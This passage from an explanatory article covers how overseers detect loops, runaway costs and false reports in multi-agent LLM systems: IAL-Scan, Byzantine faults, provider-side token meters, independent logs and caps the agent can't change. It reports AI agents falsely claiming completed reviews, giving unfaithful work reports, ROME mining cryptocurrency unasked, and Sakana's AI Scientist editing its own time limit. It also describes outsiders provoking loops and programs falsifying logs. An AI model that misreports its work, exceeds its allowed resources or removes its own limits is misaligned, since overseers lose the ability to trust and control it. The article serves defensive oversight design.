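"Failure" is a strong word for these findings, because the researchers confirmed them by reading the code, not by making the agents loop, and some may never have caused trouble. LangGraph's default step limit would stop a cycle between steps, though not a loop like NVIDIA's, so it is also unclear how many of the 23 failures in LangGraph projects are unbounded. Hou and colleagues rejected one report about another framework because a default limit covered the loop, but they don't explain how they treated LangGraph's default.

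### Could a coding agent do the same job?

Hou and colleagues also gave the 264 projects to Codex, and separately had GPT-5.5 read each project's files one at a time. Each had up to three minutes per project.

| Method | Reports | Of the 68 failures | Tokens per project | Seconds per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAL-Scan without the model filter | 340 | 68 | 0 | 3.8 |
| IAL-Scan | 74 | 68 | 4,200 | 31.2 |
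| Codex | 140 | 50 | 141,900 | 116.0 |
| GPT-5.5, file by file | 183 | 23 | 18,100 | 34.4 |

IAL-Scan used about one thirty-fourth as many tokens as Codex, but its advantage in finding failures is less certain. The 68 failures are the ones IAL-Scan had reported, so it could not miss any. Codex ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects, and might have found more with ten minutes each. GPT-5.5 read only 12,958 of the 34,634 files, and many of those only in part.

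The two alternatives also found seven real failures that IAL-Scan had missed, bringing the known total to 75, of which IAL-Scan found 91%. Its true recall, the share of all existing failures that it finds, can't be calculated because nobody knows how many failures exist. The researchers tried the alternatives only on projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so any loop it failed to recognise in the other 6,285 projects would have gone unnoticed.

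### What a clean result leaves open

The 47 projects with confirmed failures are only 0.7% of the total, but the other 99.3% aren't necessarily safe. IAL-Scan covers only Python code and eight frameworks, and it has trouble with custom schedulers and other unusual designs. The projects are all open source, so companies' private code may be better or worse.

Hou and colleagues also deliberately exclude loops that can be detected only from the meaning of the agents' messages. For example, if the coder and the reviewer are limited to 1,000 rounds, their loop is bounded even if they argue over variable names in every round.

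A limit in the code may also fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that all 69 loops in their catalogue declared a time limit that the software checked only between attempts. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds spent over 300 seconds on a single attempt. An analyser that relied on the declared limit would have classified this loop as bounded.

### What only the code or only the run can show

Static analysis can examine branches that no run has used yet, whereas a log without a loop shows only that the agents didn't loop that time. A monitor would detect Bisheng's second branch only after a model had asked for the wrong tool. Static analysis can also show that a loop must end, provided the code limits the number of rounds and each round is sure to end. A log of an unfinished run can't show this.

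Monitoring can show whether a particular run is wasting time. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as any repeat of an earlier tool call that returns the same result. In one example, an agent searches for an unvisited server three times and gets the same one each time, because it never marks the server as visited. The code gives the agent a tool for marking servers, which is all it needs to avoid the loop, so its failure to use the tool is visible only in the run.

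Some loops aren't in the code. The relay between Ash and Flux came from a researcher's instructions on Discord, so an analyser would not have found it in either agent's program beforehand. Xavier and colleagues also point out that some frameworks let agents change the workflow during a run, for example by adding another agent. After each change, the earlier check no longer applies and the software has to repeat it.

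Choosing the size of a limit also takes evidence from real runs. Of the 69 loops that Bhardwaj and colleagues examined, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts. That was enough for the demonstration program, which needed 0.4 seconds per attempt. But when they timed real agents, the median turn took 48 seconds, so enforcing the 60-second limit would have stopped most of them by their second attempt. Similarly, IAL-Scan can show Bisheng's developers where a limit on searches belongs, but they would need records of real conversations to know whether ten searches are enough.

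## When a participant lies or an outsider provokes the loop

Records of real runs help an owner choose a limit only if the records are true. The classical algorithms take this for granted. A process may be slow, and in some versions it may crash, but whatever it reports is correct. Even the crash-tolerant version of Safra's algorithm by Fokkink and colleagues doesn't cover a process that keeps running and passes on a wrong count. Each kind of detector depends on a different report:

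| Detector | Depends on | What a false report can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra–Scholten | Acknowledgements | Announce completion while agents are working, or postpone it forever |
| Wait-for graph | Reports of who is waiting for whom | Create a phantom deadlock or hide a real one |
| Snapshot | Recorded states and markers | Show a state the system could never have reached |
| Hop counter | The number on each message | Remove the limit, or stop healthy work |
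| Repetition rule | The record of tool calls | Hide repeats, or invent them |
| Progress monitor | The agent's account of its work | Make a stalled task look finished |
| Spending cap | The meter | Let spending continue past the cap |

Moving the bookkeeping from the model to the program that runs it removes the model's mistakes, but the overseer then depends on that program.

### What it costs to tolerate lies

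A process with a *Byzantine fault* may depart from its instructions in any way, including by sending conflicting messages to different recipients. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

Suppose an orchestrator tells the coder and the reviewer either to stop or to continue, and both must do the same. The reviewer is told to stop, but the coder says it was told to continue. Either the coder is lying or the orchestrator gave two different orders, and the reviewer can't tell which. Lamport and colleagues show that no method works for three participants if one may lie, and that tolerating m liars requires at least 3m + 1 participants. *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Causal Ordering* (2026) notes that tolerating m crashes requires only 2m + 1.

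With four participants, the orchestrator sends its order to three agents, each agent tells the other two what it heard, and each follows the majority. This takes 3 + 3 × 2 = 9 messages instead of 3. For n participants and m liars, the same method takes

(n − 1) + (n − 1)(n − 2) + … + (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − m − 1)

messages, which is 156 for two liars among seven participants and 3,609 for three among ten. Later methods need far fewer messages. If participants sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the coder can no longer misquote the orchestrator, and the minimum of 3m + 1 no longer applies.

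All this effort helps the honest agents agree, but it doesn't ensure that what they agree on is true. If the coder falsely announces that it is idle, the honest agents can agree on what it announced, but the coder is still working. Extra participants help an overseer only if several of them can observe the same fact independently.

That also explains a result that seems to contradict the theory. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language models kept agreeing on answers to maths problems even when six of seven members were malicious. An agent can work out a maths answer for itself, but not whether an agent on another machine is idle.

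Termination needs a weaker definition, because a Byzantine process may send messages forever. *Discovering Network Topology in the Presence of Byzantine Faults* lets honest processes keep receiving these messages as long as they no longer change anything. An overseer could similarly consider a group of agents finished once the honest members have stopped reacting.

### Mistakes, outsiders and concealment

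Agents often make false reports without any outside provocation. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. It falsely claimed a full review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. The measure makes no assumption about intent, so it doesn't show that these were all honest errors, but the task gave the agents no reason to hide anything.

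False reports are also common in everyday work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). An unsupported claim can still be true, so the share of reports containing a falsehood is probably lower.

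The program that runs the agent can also be at fault. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model. If an agent kept sending a rejected reply, a repetition rule applied to the saved record would not detect the repeats, but the owner would still pay for every attempt.

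Outsiders can also provoke loops. In tests on eight agents, *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of steps 3.57 times on average and 25 times at most. There is less evidence that anyone does this in practice. Google's security team scanned an archive of the public web and found some sites that try to waste the resources of AI programs that read them. Google classes these sites as attempts to keep AI readers away, separately from malicious attempts to influence AI programs, which cover stealing data and destroying files. Google reports that the malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this figure doesn't measure growth in provoked loops.

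The evidence for concealment is the weakest. The best-known case comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes training a model called ROME to act as an agent. During training, the agent mined cryptocurrency on some of the researchers' graphics processors without being asked. Their cloud provider's firewall alerted the researchers, who at first suspected a configuration error or a break-in. When they compared the times of the alerts with their own logs, they found the agent's tool calls. Because the unauthorised work was in the logs, the case doesn't show that the agent hid anything.

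An overseer seldom knows which of the three causes led to a false report, so the most useful defences work without the agent's cooperation.

### Letting the model provider keep count

An agent has to call its model to choose its next action. If another company hosts the model, that company counts the tokens in every call to bill for them, and its count doesn't depend on anything the agent reports. Some providers also store the calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and every copy exactly matched their own log, which they had kept outside the program that ran the agents.

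To make use of this, an owner should give each agent or job its own account key. If ten agents share one key, the bill can show overspending but not which agent is responsible. Ideally, a separate program, called a *proxy*, holds the key instead of the agent and forwards the agent's requests to the provider. The proxy can then enforce a limit before each call. It also keeps its own count of usage, which the owner can use to check the provider's count, since the provider earns more when agents use more.

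The meter works only if the agent has no other way to reach a model. In Dai and colleagues' strictest test, the proxy was the agent's only connection to the outside, and no other connection succeeded in any of 84 runs.

Agents can also waste resources other than tokens. A token meter would have shown almost nothing of ROME's mining, because the graphics processors did the work without further model calls. Computing time, storage, outgoing traffic and paid services each need their own meter.

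### A log with a second writer

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write their logs to an ordinary file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The paper recommends append-only storage that only the program running the agent can write to. This protects existing entries, but it can't reveal an entry that was false when written.

A *hash chain* has the same limit. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues built a chain into one program and then made the program falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed an entry afterwards.

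A separate log, kept by a process outside the program's control, caught all 28. It recorded every request to the model, every reply, every process that started and every file that changed. Dai and colleagues then checked the program's own log against it for missing entries and for extra ones, which had been invented or altered.

In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. But the rules need tuning, because on an earlier set the same check flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers extended their list of exceptions, mostly to cover the last tool result of a run, which never goes back to the model.

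Language models that read only the program's own log did much worse. One detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered logs, while another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Adding a second log is therefore more worthwhile than having a model read the first more carefully. The second log needs no model calls, and a repetition rule applied to it would also count the replies that SWE-agent leaves out. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a second log.

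Zhao and colleagues (2026) use an invented example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* to explain what such a log can prove. An agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The log is incomplete even though its signature is valid. The agent may have sent the fourth email, or a person may have used the account.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record, no reliable rule can confirm that it took none. Such claims are easier to refute than to confirm. An overseer needs 101 gateway entries that clearly belong to the agent to refute "the agent sent at most 100 emails", but confirming it also requires knowing that every email must pass through the gateway.

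Someone has to combine the logs from a group of agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this job to whoever operates the orchestration layer. That makes sense when the operator is a company, but an orchestrator that is itself an agent shouldn't write the only record of what it delegated.

### Who may start a job

Lamport and colleagues' solution without signatures assumes that a recipient knows who sent each message. That isn't always true of agents that communicate through shared files or a common account. If the program around each agent signs its messages, including the job number and hop count, nobody further along can alter either without detection. The program should keep the signing key where the model can't read it. Otherwise, someone who misleads the model with text could also get the key and impersonate the agent.

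Signatures can't stop a participant from opening a new job with a fresh count, so recipients should accept a new job only with permission from someone entitled to start one. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between a confirmation recorded by the agent's own chat interface and a *grant* issued by a separate server after a person has approved it. In their example, a grant names the recipient of an email and the exact attachment. For delegated work, it could name the owner, the agents involved and the total number of steps. Ash and Flux would then have needed their owner's permission to start the relay.

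### Limits the agent can't change

In 2024, Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, an agent that runs experiments and writes papers, sometimes modified and launched its own execution script, and that it tried to extend a time limit by editing the code when its experiments ran too long. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes a more ordinary explanation from Jimmy Koppel, who had looked into the case. He explained that the coding tool shows the model an error and prompts it for a fix, and removing the limit is an obvious fix for a timeout error.

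Koppel's explanation is plausible, and it makes the practical problem worse, because an agent that isn't trying to escape its limits may still delete them while tidying up. A time limit belongs in the operating system, under an account the agent can't use. A token limit belongs in the proxy or with the provider, and a limit on emails or payments belongs in the gateway that sends them. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway also check the grant before it delivers anything, which prevents the damage instead of recording it.

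### Accurate records of useless work

Suppose the coder reads 400 web pages to compare two software libraries. The question may be hard, the coder may have misunderstood it, or one of the pages may have provoked the search. The token count, the signatures and both logs would be accurate and look the same in all three cases. They would show how many tokens the work used and who asked for it, but not whether it was worth doing.

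Whatever misleads an agent can also mislead a judge that reads the agent's messages. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges took confident language as evidence that a task was complete. In another set of tasks, where the agents wrote no closing messages, the judges favoured long and complex sequences of actions, and the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. Checking the result itself is safer, for example by running the comparison's code samples.

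When nobody can check the result, the owner can still limit the loss by setting the cap based on what the job is worth. If the comparison is worth $20, a cap of $5 means a useless search costs at most $5. But a cap at five times the usual cost won't stop a provoked loop that only triples that cost.

### Getting honest work stopped

A stricter detector gives outsiders another way to do harm, because anyone whose messages count towards a shared limit can help use it up. Suppose an agent answers 200 customers a day at about 40 cents each, under a daily cap of $100. If one person runs up $60 in the morning, the remaining $40 pays for only 100 of the others. With an additional cap of $2 per customer, that person could use at most $2, and the agent could still answer everyone else. The per-customer cap works only if opening a new account takes some effort.

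Filters for suspicious text carry a similar risk. Google searched web pages for phrases typical of attempts to manipulate AI programs and found that most matches were harmless, many of them from research papers and articles about security. If an overseer stopped an agent at every such phrase, the agent would be useless for reading about security, and anyone could stop it by quoting one. Google added a model to judge the context, followed by human review, but these steps are slow for an agent at work, though practical for a study.

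Agents may also lie in their reports to an overseer. If at most m agents may be lying, an overseer that waits until m + 1 of them report the same problem can be sure that at least one report is honest. The honest agent may still be mistaken, and reports from agents that repeat what a liar told them don't count as independent.

An overseer should decide how firmly to respond based on who can trigger the alarm. A job that exceeds its own budget on the provider's meter can stop automatically. An alarm that outsiders can set off should pause only the job concerned, and the log should record whose messages triggered it. If one sender causes most of the false alarms, the owner can block that sender without changing the detector.
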